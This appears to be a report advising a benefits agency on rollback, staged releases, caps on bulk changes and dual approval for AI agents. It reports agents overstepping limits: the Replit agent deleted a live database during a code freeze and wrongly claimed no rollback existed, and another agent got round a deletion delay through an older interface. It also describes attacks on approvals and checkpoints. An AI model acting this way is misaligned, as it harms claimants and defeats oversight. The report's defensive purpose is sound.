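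On 13 repair problems in an emulated cloud, using GPT-4o, undo made a large difference:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying without undo barely helped, because each failed repair left more damage for the next attempt to fix. The best competing agent solved 6 problems, taking 223 seconds and costing $0.21 on average. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved half and the reference agent about 9 percent. That result is weaker than it looks, because in eight of those problems STRATUS relied on restarting programs, which cleared the simulated faults but would not fix a real misconfiguration.

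The undo stack would be fairly easy for a benefits agency to copy, but the severity score would be harder. A crashed server raises an alert, whereas a wrongly closed case looks exactly like a correctly closed one, so the score would not change and the software would keep the closure. The agency's commit check therefore needs evidence that the agent did not use, such as a recent visit to a local office by a claimant who has supposedly moved abroad. STRATUS also assumes that nobody else makes changes while the agent works, but the agency can't stop thousands of caseworkers from editing records, so the undo has to check each record for later changes.

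### Checking a whole task before it takes effect

Some errors are visible only when several steps are viewed together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads system logs containing a secret key, summarizes them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Similarly, a benefits agent could read a medical file and then mention the illness in a note to the school meals office.

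Cordon stages the agent's file changes, holds its messages in an outbox and records which earlier results went into each change and message. At the end of the task, it checks everything together. Before applying the changes, it writes a manifest listing what it is about to change and send. If the computer crashes at that point, Cordon compares the manifest with the files and either finishes the job or reverses it. If the crash interrupts a command, a person has to review the damage because the software can't determine how far the command got. Cordon does not resend a message that may already have been sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

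The researchers built 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent always caused harm, for example by leaking a secret or deleting many files. Their adaptations of existing defenses stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, so an agency should expect a lower rate on errors nobody anticipated. For example, Cordon would probably not stop an agent that acted on a wrong but plausible reading of a benefit rule.

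A separate test of rollback used five scripted failures and no AI model. Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Two standard Git commands left a median of 73 unwanted differences and failed every trial, while a more thorough Git cleanup passed 12.

With an approver who accepted every request, average task time rose about 23 percent, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. The increase includes the wait for approval, and an official with other work would take far longer than six seconds to respond. All these timings come from the 45 risky workflows, so they do not measure how much Cordon slows down harmless work. Cordon did not make agents less accurate on two sets of ordinary tasks. Scores rose from 87.5 to 90 percent on one and stayed at 100 percent on the other.

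Cordon can reverse only changes that pass through its own tools, and the prototype does this for files on a single computer. An agency would have to build the same staging for its case database. Changes to anything another organization controls would go through the outbox, and after their release Cordon can only help staff trace them and compensate for them.

### When a restored agent forgets a payment

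Many agent products offer a "rewind" button that restores the agent's memory and perhaps some files, but it doesn't recover money the agent has sent. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of rollback: reverting something the agent has stored, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect in the outside world. They reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 had a rollback mechanism, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. They call the counts rough estimates, but because they searched specifically for work on rollback, the true share may be even lower. Evidence from real use is even scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found one production study of agent applications.

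*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how restoring only an agent's memory can make it pay twice. An agent makes up a reference number and transfers $500 to Bob. A faulty reply from another service then crashes the agent, and the software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no memory of paying, so it pays again with a new reference number, and Bob gets $1,000. An ordinary program would normally resend the same number, which would let the bank spot the duplicate. If Bob runs the service that sent the faulty reply, he can cause the crash on purpose.

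In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 runs that included a restore and in none of the 10 that didn't. Setting the model to its least random mode does not reliably prevent the double payment, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the model's output.

A restore can also bring back a used approval. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, lets the agent do it, rewinds to the moment after the approval and has the agent delete another customer's data. Reusing the approval worked in both attempts when the server checked only that it was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

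Agent-building toolkits do not reliably prevent repeats either. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five of them with scripted tasks and found that no two behaved alike. After a crash, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as done. CrewAI, the toolkit on which STRATUS runs, repeated completed steps after a restore, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, every process carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test settings, so a single approval could release several payments. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage, where only one claim can succeed.

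For payments, the harness should build the idempotency key from facts that stay the same on a retry, such as the case number, the month and the type of payment. The model should have no part in choosing it. If a restored agent tries to pay a claimant's June benefit again, the payment system will find that it already has an order with that key. If the second order is for a different amount, the system should stop and refer the order to a person. The list of completed payments and used approvals must be kept outside the checkpoint, where a restore cannot change it.

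Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which a second AI model compares each new call with a log of past ones. If the call means the same thing as an earlier one, the agent gets the old result back. If the recipient or purpose has changed, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They have not built this, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be tricked. A payment order has fixed fields, which an ordinary program can compare more safely.

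An agent that forgets everything after a rollback may repeat the mistake that led to it. The method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's surroundings but keeps notes on what the agent tried and why that failed. It raised average success on three benchmarks by up to 6.57 percentage points. The notes leave out claims about the current state, since the rollback may have made them false. In the benefit review, the notes should include "this wage record belongs to another person" but not "the monthly benefit is $1,300".

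### Why the agent cannot judge whether recovery is possible

The coding agent that wrongly ruled out a rollback in Vanlightly's account was Replit's, a software company's product. In July 2025, it deleted user Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything.

A model can write confidently that deleted files have no backup without having checked. Staff who believe this may spend weeks asking claimants for old letters while the recovery period for the files runs out. A false report that the agent has restored everything is just as dangerous, because staff may stop looking. The harness should get the list of available copies from the backup system, and a person should attempt the restore and compare the totals before anyone declares the data lost or recovered.

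### Who writes and tests the compensations

According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM has the AI model write the compensations while it plans the workflow. This lets an agent handle a combination of steps that no developer foresaw. But if the model wrongly treats reopening a case as also restoring the deductions, its compensation will omit the step that restores them, and a test that the same model writes may check only whether the case is open.

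Other designs give the agent less freedom. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which deals with recovery from software failures, an agent can propose repairs only from seven fixed operations. Separate software checks each proposal before running it and, if it rejects the proposal, reports the broken rule to the agent. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot with agents that configure computer networks, engineers write and test the whole transaction once, in a layer below the agent. Agents with these higher-level tools succeeded more reliably, but the tools did not change the rate of collateral damage. Instead, the network's built-in separation between customers limited the damage.

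A government agency should probably have the team that owns each tool write its compensation, and let the agent decide only which tools to use. This also makes testing manageable, because 20 tools have only 20 pairs of action and compensation to test, even though an agent can combine them into 3.2 million different five-step sequences. For each pair, testers can run the action and its compensation, run the compensation a second time, have a colleague edit the record in between, and cut the power just after the action. A tool that has no compensation, such as one that releases letters, should need separate approval or come last.

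Pairs of actions and undo steps that work separately can still interfere with each other, so the agency also has to test its common workflows by making each step fail in turn. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents this way, using 36 workflows and 36 faults from eight business fields. It gives separate scores for how well an agent does a task and how well it recovers when something breaks partway through. A buyer can ask a vendor for both scores, since the success rate on runs without faults doesn't measure recovery.

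Compensations also go out of date. If developers change the "lower benefit" tool to also adjust a housing supplement but don't update C2, a rollback will restore the $1,500 and leave the supplement wrong. The agency should repeat the tests whenever a tool or its compensation changes, and keep the new version from the agent until both pass.

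## Releasing new software and new models in stages

A new version of an agent can pass every test its developers wrote and still make mistakes on real cases, because those cases contain combinations nobody thought to test. In a staged release, the agency gives the new version a small share of the work and checks the results before giving it more.

### The procedure

Suppose the benefits agency has a new version of the agent that reviews its million cases. Nobody knows that this version wrongly ends 4 percent of them.

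| Stage | What the new version does | Total cases wrongly ended |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Decides old files again, on a copy of the data | 0 |
| Shadow run | Decides current cases while the old version does the real work | 0 |
| Canary release | Decides 1 percent of cases, or 10,000 | 400 |
| Wider release | Decides 10 percent of cases | 4,000 |
| Full release | Decides all cases, with the old version ready to take over again | 40,000 |

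The past cases should include some that a tribunal has overturned, with the tribunal's ruling as the right answer. Staff can have both versions decide the same files. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often two versions choose different outcomes. If they differ on 300 of 10,000 files, staff read those 300. This misses mistakes that both versions make, and it misses differences in amount, such as when both reduce a benefit but one reduces it to $1,300 and the other to $1,030.

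In a shadow run, the software records the new version's decisions without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk medical uses. The agency has to replace every tool that changes something with a stand-in that has no real effect, or the agent being tested will close real cases. But a stand-in may report success where the real tool would have rejected the request, so a shadow run can't fully predict what the agent will do live.

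The canary release is the first stage that affects claimants. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes it as a comparison between the small group that gets the change and a control group that doesn't. The agency has to compare the two groups over the same period. If it compared June with May, it might blame the software when student benefits end, as they do every June.

It also has to count each version's results separately. Suppose the agency normally closes 1 percent of its cases a month. The canary's 400 wrongful closures raise the monthly total from 10,000 to 10,400, which looks like ordinary variation. But the canary group has 500 closures, and at the control group's rate it would have had 100.

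Before the release, the agency sets a stop threshold, such as a closure rate twice that of the control group. If a faulty version closes about 50 of the first 1,000 canary cases instead of 10, and the software checks the rate at that point, it can stop with about 40 people wrongly cut off. A cap on the number of closures per run would limit the damage further. The threshold won't catch a version that closes the usual number of cases but picks the wrong ones, so staff also have to read a sample of decisions.

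### How many decisions to read

The formula for checking a sample of restored records also gives the number of decisions to read. At an error rate of 4 percent, the probability that 75 randomly chosen decisions include at least one error is 1 − 0.96⁷⁵, or about 95 percent. At 0.1 percent, the same probability requires about 3,000 decisions. At three minutes per decision, reading them takes less than four hours in the first case and 150 hours in the second. Even an error rate of 0.1 percent would affect 1,000 people in this caseload.

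These figures assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they miss half, they need to read about 150 decisions instead of 75. It makes sense to do this reading during the shadow run, because errors found then haven't caused anyone to lose a payment.

The old version makes mistakes too, so a single error in the new one does not show that it is worse. To distinguish an error rate of 4 percent from one of 2 percent, the agency would need to review about 1,140 decisions from each version, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

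### Feature flags

A feature flag is a switch that turns a function on or off without installing new software. The agency can install the new version with the flag off, so nothing changes for claimants. A week later, a manager turns it on for 1 percent of cases. The software picks them by case number, so a case stays with the same version from one step to the next. If something goes wrong, turning the flag off sends new work to the old version within seconds, whereas reinstalling the old software might take hours. Reviews already under way still need to finish or roll back.

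The off position needs testing as well. On December 5, 2025, the internet company Cloudflare (2025) used an emergency switch to turn off an internal testing tool. The switch took effect across its whole network within seconds and exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected websites accounting for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Cloudflare had used the switch many times before, but never on the type of rule involved here.

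According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the company now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if monitoring detects a problem. An agency's stop switch for its agent can't take effect gradually, because the agent would go on closing cases in the meantime. The agency should keep that switch simple and use it regularly in drills.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

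On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and public offices. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff had to repair many of the crashed ones by hand. By July 29, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

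CrowdStrike staged releases of its main program. Its own staff got each version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the July update was configuration data, which the program uses to recognize suspicious behavior, and the company did not release that data in stages.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to an update format with 21 fields, for which the program supplied only 20 values. Tests and earlier updates accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the July updates required a specific value there, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash Windows. CrowdStrike had trusted the update partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. An agency could easily become just as confident after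 four uneventful changes to its agent's instructions.

The crashes came so quickly that a small canary release would almost certainly have caught the fault. CrowdStrike now releases each such update to a canary group first, then to successively larger groups of computers, waiting after each step. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates. According to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft requires security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually and monitor them.

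Gradual release cannot reveal a fault in code that does not run during the early stages. Google released a change to its cloud service region by region from May 29, 2025, but the faulty code did not run until a policy change on June 12 triggered it and caused an outage, according to the incident report quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025). Google wrote that a feature flag would have exposed the fault before release. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questions this, since the fault had not appeared during two weeks of live use either. A benefits agency faces the same problem with rules that apply once a year, and has to test them with made-up cases.

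### Going back does not repair the data

When the agency returns to the old version after the canary release, the 400 cases stay closed. Staff have to find and reopen them, which is much easier if the software has stored the version number with every decision.

The old version may also be unable to read what the new one wrote. Suppose the database has one address field per claimant, and the new software needs separate home and mailing addresses. If developers replace the old field in one step, the old software stops working. They can instead make the change gradually:

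| Step | Change | What happens if the agency goes back one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add two empty fields | Nothing, because no program uses them |
| 2 | Have all programs write to the old and new fields but read only the old one | The old field is complete |
| 3 | Copy existing addresses into the new fields and compare them | No program reads the copies yet |
| 4 | Release, in stages, a version that reads the new fields and still writes to all three | The old field is up to date |
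| 5 | Stop writing to the old field | Staff must first bring the old field up to date |
| 6 | Delete the old field | Staff must rebuild it from the new fields or a backup |

During step 4, both versions are running. If a claimant enters a separate mailing address and a caseworker then edits her file in the version that supports only one address, the edit may overwrite both. The agency can use a feature flag to keep separate mailing addresses off until every program reads the new fields. It should also wait a few months before step 5, because going back is no longer easy after that.

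### What counts as a version of an agent

An agent's behavior depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and approval rules as well as its program code, and *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes all of these in the version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration, not the model alone. If developers rewrite the instructions for a new model and then restore only the old model, the agency is running a combination that nobody has tested.

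Some teams roll back single components. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose operators can do this because they log each component separately and use a fixed format for data exchanged between components. Most agencies would be safer restoring the whole tested set of components, except for permissions, because an old configuration, like an old backup, can bring back access that the agency has withdrawn.

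A change to a model's instructions needs the same staged release as new code. In experiments reported in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), sensible-looking additions improved some results and worsened others. The paper recommends giving a changed version 5 to 10 percent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) starts at 1 to 5 percent and repeats the full set of tests before any change of model. Two days may be enough for a customer service chatbot but may be too short for benefits software, because someone whose benefit has ended may not find out until the next payment fails to arrive.

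A supplier can also change the model without telling its customers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a hosted model's behavior may change while its version name and web address stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months to detect shifts in the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of the reply. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, and 34 of the changes involved open-weight models, which anyone can download. An agency can control when such a model changes if it runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, but not if it rents the model from a hosting company.

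*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever the supplier releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again. This is a sound rule for an agent that can end benefits, but the agency has to notice the new release, and somebody has to do the agent's work while it is suspended.

The supplier may retire the old model while the agency is still testing the new one, leaving the agency no version to return to. If testing takes 30 days and claimants have 75 days to complain, the contract should keep both models available for at least 105 days. It should also specify the exact model version and require notice of any change.

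### Australia's Statement 36

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* says agencies "must" release AI systems in phases. Its guidance advises agencies to understand automatic model updates, including whether they can turn these off. Everything in Statement 36, which covers going back to an earlier version, is worded as a "should".

The Digital Transformation Agency sets out four criteria. An agency should have a strategy for rollout and rollback that protects data from corruption. It should be able to divide traffic between the old and new versions without overloading the new one, and check that a service is stable before sending it any work. If the new version fails, the agency should return to the last stable one. The software should do this automatically for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and a person should decide how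 to handle the rest. A 2026 addendum on AI agents adds kill switches.

These criteria work well for software that crashes, but a wrongly closed case raises no alert. An agency should therefore include wrong decisions in its definition of a critical failure, for example by using the closure-rate threshold above. The four criteria also don't require the agency to find and correct the decisions that the failed version made.

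*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide by CISA and the FBI in the US and the ACSC in Australia, recommends that software makers set written limits on acceptable error rates, have an emergency stop during the rollout, and check that a rollback has worked. A buyer can ask a vendor to show all three.

### Where government differs

Companies often try changes first where a failure would do them the least harm. Cloudflare starts some updates with customers who don't pay, and Microsoft suggests putting "lower-valued assets in earlier rings". A benefits agency has no equivalent group, because no claimant matters less than another. If it starts with one region, claimants there bear all the early errors, and their cases may not resemble those elsewhere. Random selection spreads the risk more fairly and gives a better comparison between the old and new versions, but two neighbors with identical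 facts may get different decisions, which could be hard to defend in court.

To reduce the unfairness, the agency can let the new version continue or raise benefits automatically but send every proposed closure to a caseworker. In the 1 percent release, caseworkers would review about 500 closures, which would take 25 hours at three minutes each. Random selection also produces very few examples from small groups. If one claimant in 1,000 has a foreign pension, a canary of 10,000 contains about ten such cases, so the agency should include extra ones in the shadow run.

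Some errors become visible only when somebody wins an appeal months later. *Canary Release* gives the expected length of a canary rollout as minutes or hours. Google advises that a rollout should last at least as long as one unit of work. For an ended benefit, that arguably includes the time to complain. Waiting 75 days after each of three live stages would take more than seven months, and by then the rules or the mix of claimants may have changed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on canary releases of models when conditions change in this way. A reasonable compromise is to judge the 1 percent stage by reading decisions, then wait the full 75 days at 10 percent. If a tribunal later overturns a decision, staff can use the stored version number to find similar decisions by the same version.

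Legal start dates can rule out gradual release. If a law raises a benefit for everyone on April 1, the agency can't start by paying the new rate to only 1 percent of claimants. It can install the software in February with the flag off, calculate every April payment in a shadow run, and turn the flag on for everyone on April 1. After that, the agency can't lawfully fall back on the old version, because it pays the old rate. If only the amount changes, keeping the rates in a separate table that both versions read solves this problem. A change to the structure of the benefit needs its own fallback, such as a provisional payment that the agency corrects later, if the law allows one.

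People tend to forget the flag after such a change. Ten leftover flags allow 1,024 combinations of settings, and nobody will have tested most of them. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital reused an old flag for a new function but failed to install the new code on one of its servers. On that server, the flag activated a function that the firm had stopped using years earlier, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Government systems often run for decades, so each flag needs an owner and a removal date. The old benefit rules that the agency keeps for correcting past months should not depend on flags, because the software can select them by the date of entitlement.

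## Capping how much one operation can change

A canary release limits the damage only while a version is new. Once the agent decides all cases, a faulty travel record feed or a badly worded instruction can still lead it to close thousands by mistake, so the agency also needs a permanent limit on how many cases one operation can change.

### The arithmetic of containment

If the software permits at most *r* closures a day and staff need *t* days to notice an error and stop the agent, at most *r* × *t* people can wrongly lose their benefit. With a cap of 2,000 closures a day and three days to notice and stop the agent, at most 6,000 people would lose their benefit instead of 40,000, and they would lose at most $9 million in monthly payments instead of $60 million.

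A cap slows the error down but doesn't correct the faulty rule. At 2,000 closures a day, the agent would still close all 40,000 cases in 20 days. If nobody investigates until claimants complain about a missed payment, the cap may protect no one. Reaching the cap should therefore alert a person, and the agent should stay off until that person restarts it, rather than resuming automatically at midnight.

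The definition of a day also matters. An error that starts on Monday evening and takes 72 hours to stop spans four calendar days, so a cap that resets at midnight would allow 8,000 closures. A cap on the total for the past 24 hours would keep the maximum at 6,000.

An agent that closes a case every 0.72 seconds uses up a daily cap of 2,000 closures in 24 minutes, probably before anyone has noticed. If the agent is also limited to 250 closures an hour, a supervisor who stops it after two hours limits the damage to 500 people.

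### Limits for different acts

Some acts need tighter limits than others, and a count alone is not enough. A misplaced decimal point can turn a payment of $1,500 into one of $150,000, which still counts as one payment. The benefits agency might choose these limits:

| Act | Most per hour | Most per day | Dollar ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a benefit | 250 | 2,000 | $3 million in monthly benefits a day |
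| Change a bank account | 20 | 100 | $150,000 in monthly benefits a day |
| Order a back payment | 50 | 300 | $5,000 per payment and $600,000 a day |

The agency can also divide its case database into 20 parts of 50,000 cases and give each agent a credential for only one part. A thief who steals one credential can then reach 5 percent of the caseload. But if all 20 agents follow the same faulty instruction, they will still close the same 40,000 cases between them.

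### Previews and automatic halts

Before a bulk operation runs, the software should show how many cases it will change, how much money is involved and a few examples. If someone has left a condition out of a filter, a preview that shows 1,000,000 cases instead of the expected 300 makes the mistake obvious.

The data may change between the preview and the operation, so the software can make the changes in one database transaction, count the affected rows and commit only if they are the ones in the preview. The preview has to count people as well as rows, because lowering the income limit in a settings table changes one row but could end benefits for thousands of people.

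An automatic halt stops the agent when its volume departs from the usual range. An agency could adapt a rule from *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which deals with attacks that run up an AI agent's bill. The rule triggers when the text sent to the model grows by more than a fixed amount from one turn to the next, or when its growth is large relative to the first turn and exceeds a minimum.

For closures, the agency could compare each office's daily total with its usual one. It might halt the agent if the increase exceeds 100, or if it exceeds both 50 and twice the usual number:

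| Usual closures | Closures today | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | The agent continues, because an increase of 9 is below the minimum |
| 20 | 90 | The agent stops, because the increase is 3.5 times the usual number |
| 200 | 350 | The agent stops, because the increase exceeds 100 |

If the software recalculates the usual number of changes too often, a slowly growing error can come to count as normal. A fixed cap will still catch it eventually. A halt triggered by completed changes comes too late to stop a single command that closes 40,000 cases, so the software also has to check the size of each command before running it.

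A halt also interrupts correct work, so an earlier warning is useful. *SPOQ* (2026), a system for coordinating coding agents, recommends warning at 80 percent of a spending limit, slowing work at 90 percent and stopping at 100 percent. With a cap of 2,000 closures, staff would get the warning at 1,600.

### Where the limit has to sit

An agent can misread or ignore a limit written in its instructions. A limit in the harness is better, but it doesn't cover a batch program or a second agent that uses another route. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the delay on the provider's website made no difference because, as Abdelwahab explains, the agent used an older programming interface.

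The system of record should therefore enforce the limit on every route that can change a case, and the agent's account should have no permission to raise the limit. The system also has to keep the count of changes. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a cap on each transfer, which software can check from the request alone, with a cap on a team's total over 24 hours, which requires a reliable record of past transfers.

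A simple count can fail when agents act at the same moment. Suppose the total stands at 1,990 and two agents each want to close ten cases. Both check the total and find room, and the day ends at 2,010, over the limit. The database can prevent this by reserving ten places for one agent before either acts. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, reserves the largest amount an operation might use. It releases the reservation if the operation certainly never started, and counts the full amount as used if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. For closures, this may stop an agent a little early, which is safer than undercounting.

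### How limits fail

An agent can stay within a per-operation limit by splitting the work, whether or not anyone intends it to. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes an agent that makes three $90 purchases in a day. Each passes its own check, but together they exceed the daily limit. Similarly, a limit of 500 closures per batch does not prevent 80 batches of 500.

Several agents can also exceed a safe total while each stays under its own limit. In an example from *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents may each order up to $50,000 of goods, but their organization can tolerate only $250,000 of exposure in a day. A price alert that reaches them all could produce $2.5 million of orders. The paper proposes that the software charge each order to a shared ledger before the order goes through. It also warns that a compromised tool may misstate the type of action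 it is taking. If "suspend" and "close" both stop a claimant's payment, they should count toward the same cap.

Shared credentials make the count unreliable. If five agents use one account, staff can't tell which is closing too many cases, and stopping the account stops all five. An agent that can use several accounts may also get a separate quota for each. Each agent needs its own identity, and the database should count its closures toward both its own limit and the agency's total. Agent libOS does something similar by counting an agent's work against both the agent and the process that started it, so an agent can't gain a new quota by creating helpers.

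Staff can also weaken a limit by lifting it routinely. If the agent reaches its cap every Monday because of weekend applications, a manager will get used to lifting the cap and will probably do so even on a Monday when something is wrong. Each exception should cover a stated number of cases, expire the same day, and require a second person's approval. If the agency needs exceptions often, it should review the cap.

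### The SEVIS terminations of spring 2025

In 2025, US officials changed thousands of records in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS) within weeks, without an AI agent. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and schools use SEVIS to track foreign students.

Andre Watson, a Homeland Security official, described the process at a hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Staff ran just under 1.3 million students' names in batches through a national crime database, which also lists missing persons and people who were arrested but never tried. More than 16,000 names matched records. After checking identities, staff sent about 6,400 names to the State Department in a series of spreadsheets.

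One spreadsheet, with 735 names, went to the State Department at 4:58 p.m. on April 1. The department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day. It separated the students by whether they had valid visas and asked Homeland Security to terminate the records of those without valid visas. Fifteen minutes later, a Homeland Security division chief told staff to terminate everyone's records.

In all of 2024, the SEVIS program itself initiated about six terminations. From January to early May 2025 it initiated about 5,500, according to testimony that the same court cited in *Bushireddy v. Lyons* (2026). The student in that case, Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, had faced a shoplifting charge. Her entry in the crime database listed the charge as dismissed, in capital letters.

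A later check found 23 cases, fewer than one in 200, in which staff had matched a student to somebody else's entry, so the matching was fairly accurate. The larger error was treating an entry as proof that the student had broken the conditions of her stay. An agency that tests only whether its agent has the right person would miss an error like this.

The terminations began around March 28, and Homeland Security reactivated the records on April 25, after students had sued across the country. The database change was quick once a court ordered it. In *B K v. Noem* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan ordered restoration on April 23, and the plaintiffs' records were active again by 5 p.m. on April 25.

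Reactivating the records left several effects of the terminations in place. SEVIS cannot delete a record's history, so a termination remains visible. On May 5, the records of eight students at one Michigan university still showed 15 to 27 days out of status. Officials had added a note that the restoration was retroactive, but the schools couldn't see it. Some schools had already told students to stop working immediately.

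The State Department had also revoked about 3,000 visas and declined to restore them, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. A student with an active record and a revoked visa can stay in the country, but can't return after a trip home without a new visa. In July 2026, the Washington court in *Mashatti v. Lyons* cited the revoked visa and the remaining history as effects that the government had still not erased.

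The government argued that a terminated record was only a red flag for investigators and did not end a student's lawful status. The Washington court rejected this in Bushireddy's case, partly because the government's own website told students with terminated records to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately. The lesson for designing a cap is to count a status change by what schools and employers will do when they read it.

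A cap based on past use would have been very low. Even a cap of ten terminations a day would have blocked the list of 735 names and allowed at most 280 terminations in the four weeks before the reactivation. A limit of 1,000 per operation would have let that list through. Leaders who are determined to raise a cap can do so, but somebody would have had to sign an exception for 735 people, and might have taken longer than 15 minutes to do so.

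### Setting a cap from past volumes

To set a cap, the agency should start with a year or two of daily totals for each type of act, and remove past errors and one-off events. The benefits agency closes about 10,000 cases a month, or 500 per working day. If its busiest ordinary day had 1,100 closures, a cap below that would stop legitimate work, and staff would soon learn to override it.

The upper bound depends on how many errors the agency can repair before the next payment is due. If checking and reopening a case takes ten minutes, 25 caseworkers can repair 6,000 cases in a 40-hour week. Dividing 6,000 by the three-day detection time gives a cap of 2,000 cases a day, which is well above the busiest ordinary day.

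If the agency could repair only 1,500 cases in time, the same calculation would give a cap of 500, which is too low for normal work. The agency would then have to detect errors within a day to raise the cap to 1,500. Detection time has to include weekends. If nobody watches the agent from Friday evening to Monday morning, the agent should not close cases then.

Past volumes can also include mistakes. If the agency has wrongly closed 100 cases a day for years, a cap based on its records will allow that to continue. The agency can find the error only by reading a sample of the decisions.

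### Lawful surges and repairs

Some lawful operations must exceed any sensible daily cap. At 2,000 cases a day, raising all one million benefits by 2 percent would take 500 days. For an annual adjustment, the agency can replace the usual cap with limits on the result. The operation may change each benefit once, by exactly 2 percent apart from rounding, and the total must rise from $1.5 billion to $1.53 billion a month. If any benefit falls or the total is wrong, the software rejects the whole operation.

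Past volumes are a poor guide to disaster aid, so the agency can base the cap on the population of the affected area instead. If 12,000 households live in a flooded district and each may receive $1,000, the agent should make at most 12,000 payments and spend at most $12 million. It can pay in batches, with a quick check after each, because a long review would leave people without money for food or shelter.

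When demand exceeds a cap, somebody has to decide who goes first. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) lists the value of the task, the agent's risk class and the order of arrival as possible rules, and leaves the choice to the organization. A benefits agency should probably put the claimants whose rent is due soonest first, because order of arrival would favor people who already know how to complain.

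A cap on daily changes can also delay the correction of mistakes. If reopening cases counted toward the same limit of 2,000 a day, correcting 40,000 wrongful closures would take 20 days, and many claimants would miss a payment. With a cap of ten changes a day, restoring 5,500 SEVIS records would have taken a year and a half.

Repairs therefore need a separate, higher limit. The agency can apply it only to a list of cases that staff have checked against the log of the faulty run, and allow the repair tool only to restore each case's earlier state. If a court ordered the agency to reinstate 40,000 people within two days, the limit would have to be at least 20,000 a day. The agency should test repairs at that speed in advance, including whether the payment system can accept so many changes.

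## Requiring a second person for dangerous operations

Caps on closures, locked backups and limits on an agent's permissions protect claimants only if no single person can override them. Dual authorization is a technical rule that lets an operation run only after two authorized people approve it. It suits rare operations that could remove the other protections.

### How it works

Suppose a manager at the benefits agency wants to raise the daily cap from 2,000 closures to 3,000 for one day.

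1. The manager enters the request. The software turns it into an exact command and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the command. The manager approves that fingerprint.
2. A second official logs in with her own account and security key. She sees the command itself and its possible effect, which is that 1,000 more people could lose their benefit that day.
3. If she doesn't respond within four hours, the request expires, because the reasons for it may no longer apply.
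4. Before running the command, the system of record computes the fingerprint again. If someone has changed 3,000 to 30,000, the codes differ and the system refuses. It also marks the approval as used, which prevents the kind of reuse that Zheng and colleagues demonstrated.
5. The software records the command, both names, the times and the result in a log that neither approver can edit.

If an AI agent requests a dangerous operation, two people still have to approve it, because one person approving an agent's proposal is ordinary human review.

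Separation of duties is a different control, which gives parts of a process to different people. For example, STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a copy of the federal control text, advises that the staff who manage access should not also manage the audit logs. But each person can still do their own part alone, so a backup administrator could delete every backup without asking anyone.

Simple sign-off is weaker still. A manager signs a form or ticket, and a technician then types the command. Nothing stops the technician from typing a different command or acting before the manager has signed.

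### The federal controls

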